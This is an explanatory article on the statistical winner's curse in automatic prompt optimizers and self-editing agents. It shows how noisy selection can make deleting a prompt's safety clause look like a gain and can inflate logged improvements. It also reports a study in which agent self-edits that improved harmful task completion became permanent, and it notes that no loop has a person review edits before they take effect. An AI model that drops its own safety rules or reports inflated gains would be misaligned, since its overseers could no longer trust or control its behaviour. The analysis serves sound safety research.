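# The winner's curse in automatic prompt optimization and the deletion of safety clauses

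## How prompt optimizers choose a prompt

In automatic prompt optimization, software writes many versions of the instructions for a language model, tests each on a small set of tasks and keeps the one with the best score. Researchers have reported large gains from this method on question answering, mathematics and spreadsheet work. However, the winning prompt's score is usually too high because luck, as well as quality, contributed to it. If that prompt also lacks a sentence that kept the system safe, leaving the sentence out can appear to have improved the score when the gain came from luck.

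A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text in response to text. A system prompt is the part of its input that a developer writes in advance and that comes before every conversation. It sets out the job, the manner and the limits. An online shoe shop might use this one for its support assistant:

> You are the support assistant of an online shoe shop. Answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns. Look up the order before you reply, and keep replies short. Never issue a refund without approval from a human supervisor.

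The last sentence, about refunds, is a safety clause, a passage in a prompt that forbids or limits some behaviour or requires confirmation before it. Removing it does not change most conversations, because most customers are not asking for a refund, whereas if the sentence about looking up the order is removed, customers get wrong answers and complain the same day.

### The loop

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to resolve more requests without human help. A developer collects 50 past requests, decides what counts as resolving each one, and starts an optimizer. A language model proposes several rewrites of the prompt. The optimizer runs the assistant on the 50 requests with each rewrite and counts the successes. If the best rewrite scores higher than the current prompt, it replaces that prompt, and the cycle starts again.

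The incumbent is the optimizer's current prompt, and a candidate is a rewrite that the optimizer proposes and scores. The optimizer chooses between them by their scores on the 50 requests, which are the selection set. Papers often call this the validation or dev set. A held-out set contains other items, used only after optimization ends to measure the resulting prompt.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put the selection step into a formula that amounts to the following. Let $c_t$ be the incumbent in round $t$ and $c'_k$ one of the $K$ candidates. Let $S(c)$ be the number of items, out of the $n$ in the selection set, on which the system succeeds with prompt $c$. The measured gain of candidate $k$ is then

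$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \frac{S(c'_k) - S(c_t)}{n}.$$

Greedy acceptance takes the candidate with the largest measured gain and keeps it if that gain is above zero. If the shop's incumbent resolves 36 of the 50 requests and four candidates resolve 33, 35, 36 and 38, the last one has a measured gain of 4 percentage points and becomes the incumbent. The formula uses only successes and failures, so the result is the same whether or not the winner still has the refund clause.

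Most systems reuse the same selection set each round, as Hu and Tang note, so the shop may rank hundreds of prompts using its 50 requests.

Several papers use "held-out" for items that the optimizer doesn't see when it writes its edits. But scores on these items then determine which edits are kept, so the items are a selection set.

### From APE to GEPA

The method dates from 2022 and 2023. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE gives a language model a few input-output pairs from a task and has it guess the instruction that would produce them. It samples many guesses to build a pool of instructions. APE scores the whole pool on a small random subset of the training examples, discards all but the top few percent, and repeats with fresh examples until few instructions remain. It then scores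 those few on the entire training set and returns the instruction with the highest score.

APE also has an iterative version, in which the model writes variations on the surviving instructions and the selection process repeats. Zhou and colleagues found that iteration improved the pool as a whole but that the top instruction tended to stay the same, so they left it off by default. Default APE therefore samples one large set of instructions and narrows it by elimination.

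*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPRO. At each step, OPRO gives the proposing model a meta-prompt that lists the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, in ascending order. The meta-prompt also contains three sample problems and a request for a new instruction that scores higher. OPRO samples eight new instructions per step, scores them all and updates the list. By default it runs for 200 steps.

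In one run on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the optimizer started with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the scoring items, and by step 6 had reached "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. Small changes in wording can have a large effect. On the GSM8K test set, the same model scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step". Such differences are the reason to search for better prompts, but they also mean that a rewrite can change the score for reasons that have little to do with its content.

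*DSPy* (2023) introduced a programming framework of the same name, which extended the idea from single prompts to programs that chain several model calls. Its compiler generates candidate instructions and worked examples for each call, then looks for the combination that does best on the developer's metric. Its best-known optimizer is MIPRO, now in its second version, MIPROv2. MIPRO, described in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), separates proposing candidates from choosing among them. It first builds a fixed pool of instructions, which a model writes given a summary of the data and the program, and worked examples, which come from runs of the program that scored well.

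MIPRO then searches the combinations using a statistical model, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which predicts from the scores so far which ones are promising. MIPRO tries those on small random batches. At intervals, it takes the combination with the best running average and scores it on the full training set. At the end, it returns the best of the fully scored combinations. MIPRO adds nothing to the pool during the search, so if every instruction in the pool lacks the refund clause, the chosen instruction will lack it too.

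Current practice centres on GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which revises prompts using written diagnoses of their failures. GEPA starts with a pool that holds only the original prompt. Each round, it picks a parent prompt from the pool and runs it on a minibatch of three training tasks. A language model receives the parent prompt, the full record of the three attempts and any written feedback, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that a search missed. The model works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt, which GEPA runs on the same minibatch. If the score rises, GEPA adds the revision to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set; otherwise, GEPA drops it. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, one extra correct answer out of three is enough for a revision to join the pool.

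GEPA uses a Pareto method to choose the parent, which is the prompt it will revise. For each validation item, it records which candidates have the best score. It discards any candidate that another one dominates, then draws a parent at random from the rest, with better odds for those that lead on more items. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore still be chosen if it is the best on a few hard items. Across four benchmarks, this method gave an average improvement of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for a variant that always revised the prompt with the highest average.

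GEPA thus keeps no single best prompt while it searches, but when the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. Its last step therefore still picks the maximum of many noisy averages. Its standing instructions to the revising model call for the input format, facts about the domain and any strategy that generalizes, but not for keeping existing prohibitions.

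The 2026 successors keep this basic procedure. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any text that a program can score, including an agent's source code, and has the user supply the scoring function. A variant in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) develops several parents at once and runs 20 full validations, compared with 30 in the GEPA runs used as a baseline.

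### Agents that edit their own instructions

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor, a search engine or a command line. Developers increasingly let an agent, or a second model, revise the text that governs the agent. That text may be a system prompt, a memory of lessons from earlier tasks, or a skill, which is a document on how to handle one family of tasks. *BONSAI* (2026) describes the usual way to improve a skill as having a model rewrite it based on the agent's failures and keeping the rewrite if a score rises. *BONSAI* itself builds a tree of such rewrites and also considers how well the later rewrites derived from each one perform.

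*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents the most fully developed version of this loop, which runs inside the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current skill. A separate optimizer model reviews the failures and successes and proposes edits that add, delete or replace a passage. SkillOpt ranks the edits and applies only the top few, up to a limit that shrinks over the run. It then scores the edited skill on a separate selection split and accepts it only if the score strictly improves. It keeps rejected edits in a buffer so that later proposals can avoid them. The finished skills are 300 to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long, after one to four accepted edits.

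The limit on edits exists because a free rewrite can erase useful rules. It probably helps prevent the loss of many rules at once, but it protects a single sentence less well, because deletion is one of the three permitted operations and removing the refund clause would take one edit.

Some self-editing agents don't compare scores at all. ACE, introduced in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), treats the prompt as a list of short items. One model call draws lessons from each attempt, another turns them into new items, and ordinary code merges these into the list. ACE can do this while the agent is in use and without correct answers, using signals such as whether the agent's code ran. It uses a list because a model that rewrote its whole context at every step sometimes shortened it drastically.

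*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes a single frozen model that solves 60 tasks and then edits the harness that runs it, meaning the system prompt, the tools and the control code. The model may change almost anything. Each iteration can add only a limited number of lines of code, but deletions do not count toward the limit. The new version replaces the old one if it passes engineering checks, such as completing a task run with a mock model, and their scores are not compared. Such a harness could also lose a safety clause, but not because a version without it got a lucky score. The statistics of selection therefore do not apply to ACE or to Xu's harness in the way they apply to SkillOpt or GEPA.

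None of these loops includes a step where a person reads an edit before it takes effect. People can read the final text, which Yang and colleagues count as an advantage of SkillOpt, but the developer decides whether anyone does.

### The deciding items and what their score counts

Published runs use small selection sets. APE has no fixed set size because it uses whatever training examples the task provides. The table lists the set sizes for the other systems that select by score.

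| System and run | Items that decide | Number of items | Candidates scored on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO on GSM8K | One fixed random sample of the training set | About 260 | Up to 1,600 |
| OPRO on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks | A fifth of each task's examples | Up to 50 | Up to 1,600 |
| MIPRO | Training set | Up to 500 | Budget of 20 to 50 full evaluations |
| GEPA, original experiments | Validation set | 45 to 300 | All that pass the minibatch gate |
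| GEPA, run by Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* | Validation set | 100 | 3 or 9 |
| SkillOpt, run by Giummarra and colleagues | Selection split | 50 or 100 | 20 |

Giummarra and colleagues ran the official GEPA and SkillOpt code with two open-weight models on their own serving setups, which is fairly typical of what a small team does today. On a set of 50 items scored right or wrong, each item is worth two percentage points, and under a rule of strict improvement, a new prompt is accepted if it scores just one item higher.

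Validation sets can get much smaller when an agent learns from its own recent work. SkillOpt's release includes a plugin routine for this kind of learning, and *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) ran it on blocks of three tasks. Any successful attempts in a block served as the validation items, so an edit was checked against at most three tasks before it could enter the permanent skill document.

Cost explains most of this, because every candidate has to be run on every item. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues assume that people who design these systems have little data and a small budget for model calls. GEPA uses most of its budget on validation, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that future work could use a smaller validation set to save money. A smaller set would make each score noisier.

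The scores that optimizers use to choose a prompt rarely measure safety. OPRO counts correct answers. MIPRO's benchmarks use accuracy, exact match or the share of relevant documents found. The GEPA runs of Giummarra and colleagues used a composite of answer quality, correctness, format and whether the call went through. SkillOpt uses each benchmark's task score. Yang and colleagues call its gate a "safety check", meaning that it protects against edits that lower that score.

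One exception is an experiment in the APE paper that scored instructions on truthfulness. Another is PUPA, one of GEPA's benchmarks, in which a trusted model rewrites a user's private question before sending it to an outside model. The PUPA score rewards good answers and penalizes leaks of personal information, and the prompt's privacy instructions grew during optimization. The starting prompt was a brief request for a privacy-preserving rewrite. Later versions contained long lists of rules about names, dates, places and web links, and the score rose from 82.3 to 94.7.

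In the plugin experiments in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, by contrast, the judge counted completing the harmful objective as success on malicious tasks. The researchers chose this so they could study the behaviour. With this scoring, an edit that made the agent better at causing harm could pass the gate and become permanent.

A developer can include safety in the score. The scoring function in *optimize_anything* can return several sub-scores, and its search can track each one separately. The shoe shop's developer would need to add both a penalty for unapproved refunds and requests in the selection set that might lead the assistant to issue one. Fifty questions about sizes and late parcels would not test for this. If the set includes refund requests but the score counts only resolved ones, an assistant that issues refunds immediately will score higher than one that waits for a supervisor.

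## Why the winning score is too high

A prompt's true accuracy is the share of all such requests, past and future, that the system would handle correctly with it. Its score on 50 requests estimates that share, but may be too high or too low depending on which 50 the developer collected. For a single prompt fixed in advance, these errors balance out on average. When an optimizer scores many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, because a prompt that did well on those 50 requests by chance is more likely to win.

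### The noise in one score

Let $p$ be the true accuracy and $n$ the number of items, drawn at random from all the requests the shop might get. Each item is a success with probability $p$, so the standard deviation of the score, roughly its typical distance from $p$, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a prompt that truly resolves 70% of requests, the score on 50 items has a $\sigma$ of 6.5 percentage points, so it will fall between 64% and 76% in roughly seven samples out of ten. Halving the noise takes four times as many items, so a developer who wants a $\sigma$ of about 3 points has to run every candidate on 200 items.

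The same prompt can also get different scores on different runs because the model's answers vary. Hu and Tang set their models to pick the most likely next word every time, which should make the output repeatable. On GSM8K, the answers to up to 9.8% of the held-out items still switched between right and wrong across runs with the same starting instruction, probably because the servers batched the requests differently.

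### The best of several noisy scores

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, even though the option chosen is worth zero.

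A short argument shows that this is general. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$, $V_i$ an estimate that is correct on average, and $i^*$ the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i V_i] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[V_i] \;=\; \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}].$$

The first step holds because the maximum is never below any of the estimates, and the last step holds because the chosen option can't be better than the best one. So the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best available option, and the chosen option may be worse than the best one. The errors don't need to be normal or independent.

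The size of the bias depends on the number of options. Let $\kappa_K$ be the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The common approximation $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ is poor for small $K$. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for $K = 4$.

Now suppose an optimizer writes 20 rewrites of the shop's prompt, that every one of them has a true accuracy of 70%, and that their errors on the 50 requests are independent. The winner's expected score is

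$$70 + 6.5 \times 1.87 \approx 82\%.$$

No rewrite is better than the others, yet one scored 82%. If the developer runs that prompt on 50 new requests, its expected score is still 70%. This is regression to the mean. A high score reflects both the prompt's quality and luck with the test items, and only the quality carries over to new items.

The bias shrinks only gradually as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The figures they first published for this case were too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate is on average 0.54 standard deviations too high (the original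 paper gave 0.22). At two standard deviations apart, the corrected figures are 92% and 0.21. An optimizer can therefore pick the best prompt and still overstate the gain.

### Scoring every prompt on the same items

The 82% figure assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, but in practice they aren't. Two prompts with 70% accuracy and independent errors would get different results on $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of the items. Rewrites of one instruction differ on far fewer. If the 50 requests happen to be easy, all 20 rewrites score high. This raises the winner's inflation (its score on the selection set minus its held-out score), but it also raises the incumbent's score, so the difference between their scores doesn't change.

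A comparison of two prompts depends only on the discordant items, those that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose any two of the shop's prompts, including the incumbent, differ on 10% of items, and each prompt is equally likely to be right on those items. Fifty requests would then include about five discordant items, and the difference in score would vary like heads minus tails in five coin tosses. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2 items, which is 4.5 percentage points. With exactly five discordant items, an edit that doesn't change true accuracy scores higher than the incumbent half the time.

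In general, if $q$ is the probability that an item is discordant and $\Delta$ is the true difference in accuracy, the measured difference has a variance of $(q - \Delta^2)/n$. Hu and Tang found that the numerator was about 0.03 to 0.2 in their runs, so the 10% disagreement in the example is ordinary.

Their model then splits the error in a candidate's measured gain into two parts:

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k.$$

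Here $\Delta_k$ is the true gain of candidate $k$ over the incumbent. All candidates in the round share the error $c$ because each is compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happened to score low on these 50 requests, every candidate's measured gain rises by the same amount. This doesn't change the candidates' order, so luck affects the choice of winner only through $\eta_k$, the error specific to candidate $k$.

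Subtracting one candidate's gain from another's cancels $c$ and leaves two candidate-specific errors. The variance of one such error is therefore half the variance of the difference between two candidates. In the example, this is $0.05/50$, and the standard deviation is 3.16 points. The winner's expected measured gain over the incumbent is

$$3.16 \times 1.87 \approx 6 \text{ points},$$

or about three extra successes out of 50. The true gain is zero. Greedy acceptance would replace the incumbent more than nine times in ten.

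In the shop's earlier round, the best of four candidates had a measured gain of 4 points. Under the same assumptions, the best of four rewrites would show a gain of 3.3 points on average even if none had any true effect.

The example treats the incumbent as one more similar prompt, so candidate-specific error accounts for half of the variance in a candidate's total error. Hu and Tang measured fractions between 0.44 and 0.60 in their experiments, which are close to the assumed half.

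### The effective number of candidates

Another measure of the similarity between prompts is the number of independent prompts that would give the same bias. In the example, the winner's score is expected to be 5.9 points too high, which is 0.91 times the standard deviation of a single score's noise (6.5 points). The expected maximum of independent draws reaches 0.91 standard deviations between three and four draws, so the 20 rewrites have an effective number of about 3.4.

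A second measure, the participation ratio, uses the correlations between the prompts' results. If every pair of the $K$ prompts has the same correlation $\rho$, the ratio equals $K / (1 + (K-1)\rho^2)$, which is $K$ for uncorrelated prompts and one for prompts that always succeed and fail together. The 20 rewrites have a correlation of 0.76, so their ratio is about 1.7.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) applied both kinds of estimate to real prompts. The study recorded which items each prompt got right on three text classification tasks, using two small open models, then repeatedly sampled from these records to simulate searches of different sizes. Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Prompts that a language model wrote in the style of APE were the most alike, which was the opposite of the study's prediction. Their effective number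 was only 2% to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and paraphrases.

The numbers in the abstract indicate that correlation reduces the bias, although the abstract says correlation inflates it beyond the textbook case of independent candidates. A smaller effective number of prompts means a lower expected maximum. The abstract also reports that a correction based on the full number of prompts overshoots badly, which would not happen if correlation made the bias larger. In theory, too, positive correlation can only lower the expected maximum for equally good prompts with normally distributed errors of equal size.

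The effective number is less reliable for estimating the size of the bias. On one of the three tasks, the winning score among 100 prompts, each tested on 100 items, was 8.8 points too high. A single score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the best of 3.5 independent draws would be less than 5 points too high on average. A developer who used the effective number in the simple formula would expect about half the measured bias.

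Older work on image classifiers points in the same direction. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The paper proves that such agreement limits the error from testing many models on one set. If two models agree on almost every image, one can't be much luckier than the other. For the ImageNet models, the paper's bound guarantees accurate scores for about four times as many models as the standard bound does.

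### The size of the overstatement

Real rewrites are not all equally good. Hu and Tang therefore let the true gains in a round vary around a mean $\mu$ with a standard deviation $s$, and assume that gains and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other. The winner then owes its lead partly to quality and partly to luck. Its expected overstatement, meaning the gain measured on the selection set minus the true gain, is

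$$\text{expected overstatement} = \kappa_K \, \sigma_w \, (1 - h_w^2) + \mathbb{E}[c].$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the 20 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | Number of candidates in the round | 20 |
| $\kappa_K$ | Expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal draws | 1.87 |
| $n$ | Number of items in the selection set | 50 |
| $v_{cc}$ | Half the per-item variance of the difference between two candidates | 0.05 |
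| $e_\eta$ | Standard deviation of the candidate-specific error, $\sqrt{v_{cc}/n}$ | 3.16 points |
| $s$ | Standard deviation of the candidates' true gains | 0 |
| $\sigma_w$ | Standard deviation of measured gains within a round, $\sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}$ | 3.16 points |
| $h_w^2$ | Share of that variance that comes from true differences, $s^2/\sigma_w^2$ | 0 |
| $\mathbb{E}[c]$ | Average shared error, which is zero on a fresh selection set | 0 |

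The product $\sigma_w \kappa_K$ is the winner's expected lead over the average candidate in its round. A fraction $h_w^2$ of this lead is real, and the rest is luck. Breeders use the same relation. If they select the cows with the highest milk yields, the daughters keep only the heritable fraction of their mothers' advantage.

When all candidates are equally good, $h_w^2$ is zero and the formula gives the same 6 points as earlier. If their true gains instead have a spread of 3.16 points, equal to that of the candidate-specific noise, $h_w^2$ is one half. The winner then leads the average candidate by 8.3 points on the selection set, and 4.2 of those points are due to luck.

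The next table applies the formula to other cases, always with two candidates differing on 10% of items. Each cell gives the expected overstatement in percentage points, first for equally good candidates and then for candidates whose true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Candidates | 16 items | 50 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.8 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 2.4 | 1.6 / 0.8 |
| 20 | 10.4 / 9.2 | 5.9 / 4.3 | 3.0 / 1.4 |
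| 100 | 14.0 / 12.3 | 7.9 / 5.8 | 4.0 / 1.9 |

Going from four candidates to 100 multiplies the overstatement by about 2.4 in every column. Using more items reduces the noise and, where candidates truly differ, makes it more likely that the winner won because it is better. Quadrupling the number of items halves the overstatement when candidates are equally good. With a true spread of 3 points, going from 50 to 200 items cuts it by about two thirds. The spread reduces the overstatement only slightly at 16 items, where the noise is nearly twice as large as the spread, but considerably at 200.

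As the selection set grows, the error in the winning score rises as a count of successes but falls as a percentage. With 20 equally good candidates, luck gives the winner about three extra successes on 50 items (6%) and about six on 200 (3%). *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) states as a general law that, for models sharing one dataset, the first fraction $\alpha$ of the observations generates a fraction $\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the total bias, so the first quarter of a selection set produces half of the extra successes.

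The slow growth with the number of candidates depends on nobody using the scores to write the candidates, a condition that optimizers often break. OPRO, for example, shows the proposing model the scores of earlier instructions. According to Mania and colleagues, the error for $k$ models chosen in advance is of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, but a simple strategy that combines models based on their scores can push the bias to order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which for 100 models is almost five times as much. Tests of popular image benchmarks on newly collected data found little or no damage of this kind, and Mania and colleagues see model similarity as one reason. However, ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so even a bias several times larger than the standard one would be small there, though not on a set of 50 requests.

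Hu and Tang tested the formula on their own candidates, which small Qwen models had written for two classification tasks and for GSM8K. They scored each candidate on 600 held-out items and repeatedly split those items into a selection set of 8 to 256 items and a remainder used to estimate the true scores. In each round, they picked the winner on the selection set and measured what fraction of its lead over the average candidate remained on the other items. Across nine settings, this fraction differed from the formula's prediction by 0.064 on average, or by 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution of true gains with the one they had measured. With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead remained, depending on the setting. The normal version predicted too large a fraction where a few rewrites were very bad, because such rewrites widen the measured spread without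 helping to separate the good candidates from each other.

### Keeping only apparent improvements

The formula describes the best candidate of a round before the optimizer decides whether to keep it. Greedy acceptance adds another filter by keeping that candidate only if its measured gain is above zero. A harmful edit can pass only if the measurement error in its favor is larger than the harm, so error raises the scores of accepted edits more, on average, than those of edits in general.

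Let $e$ be the standard deviation of the total error in the measured gain of a single candidate with no competitors. Before acceptance, the error averages zero. If the candidate's true effect is $-e$, it is accepted only when the error exceeds $e$, which happens 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that the error then averages $1.53e$. On the shop's 50 requests, where $e$ is about 4.5 points, the log would show such an accepted edit as a gain of about 2.4 points on average, although it lowers performance by about 4.5.

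The same calculation gives much smaller errors for other edits. For a neutral edit, with a true effect of zero, the average error after acceptance is $0.80e$. It falls to $0.29e$ when the true effect is $+e$, because most such edits would pass without luck. The bias from acceptance therefore depends on the kinds of edits the proposing model tends to write.

In Hu and Tang's runs, the proposing model mostly wrote harmful edits. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC, a task that involves sorting questions by the type of answer they seek. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average loss ranged from 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger proposing model made little difference. When the loop started from an already competent instruction, 5% of the rewrites on TREC were improvements.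 On Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages by intent, 45% were improvements, but only 5% gained more than 2 points.

These rates affect the size of the error. For edits accepted in the first round with 16 items, the model predicts an average overstatement of 6.0 points without the acceptance filter and 9.0 with it. The measured average was 9.1. The predictions for individual settings were less accurate, with errors of several points in both directions that partly cancel in the average. In one setting the model predicted 5.9 points and the measured overstatement was 1.9, while in another it predicted 7.0 and the measured overstatement was 12.9.

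If every proposal is harmful, the filter can make a system worse while the log shows a gain for every accepted edit. Hu and Tang analyze the case where all candidates have the same negative effect $\mu$ and the optimizer draws a fresh selection set each round. If it accepts a candidate with probability $P$ in each round, true accuracy falls by $|\mu| P$ per round on average. With 20 candidates that each lower accuracy by 1 point, and the noise of the shop's example, the optimizer would accept a candidate in roughly nine rounds out of ten. After ten rounds, the prompt would be about 9 points worse. Writing more candidates per round speeds up the decline, because noise inflates the highest score more when there are more candidates. A larger selection set slows the decline.

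On a reused selection set, the shared error $c$ no longer averages zero. The incumbent has already won on these items, so its score is inflated by luck, and a new candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It acts as a threshold that blocks some harmful edits and perhaps some good ones. In their runs with 16 items, measured gains were too high by 5.2 points on average for edits accepted against an incumbent that had already won a round. The model for fresh items gives 9.7. The smaller overstatement fits lock-in, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

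A smaller error per edit still accumulates, because each accepted edit further inflates the prompt's score by exactly the amount its gain was overstated. If the measured gains of three accepted edits are each 5 points too high, the final prompt's score is inflated by 15 points more than the starting prompt's score.

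## How much real optimizers overstate their gains

Hu and Tang tracked this build-up over complete runs in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for TREC, Banking77 and GSM8K. Each run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model read the current instruction, a description of the task and four of its own mistakes, then wrote four rewrites. The loop chose among them by greedy acceptance on 16, 64 or 256 selection items, which stayed the same throughout the run. Hu and Tang measured held-out accuracy on another 600 items that the loop never used.

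The exploratory runs had two weaknesses. Each configuration had only three runs, and the mistakes the model read came from the selection set, so a larger selection set also gave it more to learn from. For the main study, Hu and Tang drew the mistakes from a separate pool of 256 items, used a new held-out set and repeated each configuration eight times with different random seeds. They wrote down their hypotheses and statistical tests before the first run, so they could not pick the most flattering comparison afterwards.

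The table shows the results of greedy acceptance in percentage points. The inflation figures are for the final prompt, and the held-out gain compares this prompt with the starting sentence. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters.

| Model and task | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
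| 7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points too high. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). The clearest false gain was also on Banking77, where the selection score with 16 items rose by 12.5 points over the run while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. A developer who read only the log would see a large improvement and deploy a prompt no better than the one it replaced.

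With 16 items, more than half of the inflation appeared in the first three rounds, but it kept growing. Measured relative to the starting instruction and averaged over all four settings, it was 7.6 points in rounds 1 to 3 and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 items, it rose from zero to 1.7 points.

On TREC, the larger set also led to better prompts. The 1.5B model gained 24.2 points with 256 items and 13.7 points with 16. On GSM8K, there was little to gain at any size.

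The loops still accepted harmful edits with a larger set, though. Across the four settings, 19 of the 69 edits accepted with 16 items (28%) lowered held-out accuracy, as did 49 of the 150 accepted with 256 (33%). Drops of at least 1.8 points were less common with the larger set, at 17 of 150 edits (11%) compared with 13 of 69 (19%). The held-out effect of a single edit has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, so the sign of many small effects is uncertain.

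There is less support for the steady decline that greedy acceptance can cause in theory. In the exploratory runs on Banking77 with 16 items, accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points. The main study did not reproduce this drop. Its average loss was 0.6 points, and only four of its eight runs lost any accuracy. Reusing the same selection items every round may even have helped. When Hu and Tang drew new ones each round in an exploratory comparison on TREC, the loop accepted 33 edits instead of 16, and the held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This result fits the idea that an incumbent's inflated score blocks some bad edits, but the comparison had only three runs of each kind.

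Few deployed prompts are as bare as a one-sentence instruction, which is easy to improve. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from one sentence, its first rewrite delivered almost the entire gain. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from an instruction that an earlier run had already optimized. With 16 items, the loop measured gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 items, it measured gains of 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. The researchers added four of the eight runs in each group after seeing the first four, so the exact figures deserve some caution. This is still the case closest to the shoe shop's, because the prompt already works and the model proposing rewrites mostly makes it worse.

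### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang tested two established optimizers in the same way. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. They ran each configuration five times. They measured GEPA's budget in metric calls, where one call runs one prompt on one item.

After 1,000 calls, GEPA with 16 validation items had raised the validation score on TREC by 38.8 points and the held-out score by 19.2. On Banking77, the validation score rose by 18.8 points and the held-out score by 1.2. On GSM8K, where the model already solved 95% of the problems, the validation score rose by 6.2 points while the held-out score fell by 0.9. With 256 validation items, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points on every task.

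Of the 19.6-point overstatement on TREC, 14.1 points came from the winning prompt's score, which was too high, and 5.5 points came from the starting prompt's score, which was too low on the same 16 items. The starting prompt's error can be much larger with so few items. In the MIPROv2 runs on TREC, its score ranged from 30 points too low to 7 points too high.

The next table covers MIPROv2 and longer GEPA runs of 2,000 to 2,750 calls. Each cell gives the validation gain, then the held-out gain.

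| Optimizer and starting prompt | Task | 16 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 / 18.5 | 17.0 / 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 / 3.7 | 4.5 / 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimized | TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimized | Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

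The third and fourth rows are the most worrying for anyone who maintains a working prompt. In these rows, GEPA started from prompts it had already optimized. With 16 items, it measured a further gain of 25 points on each task, nearly all of which was luck.

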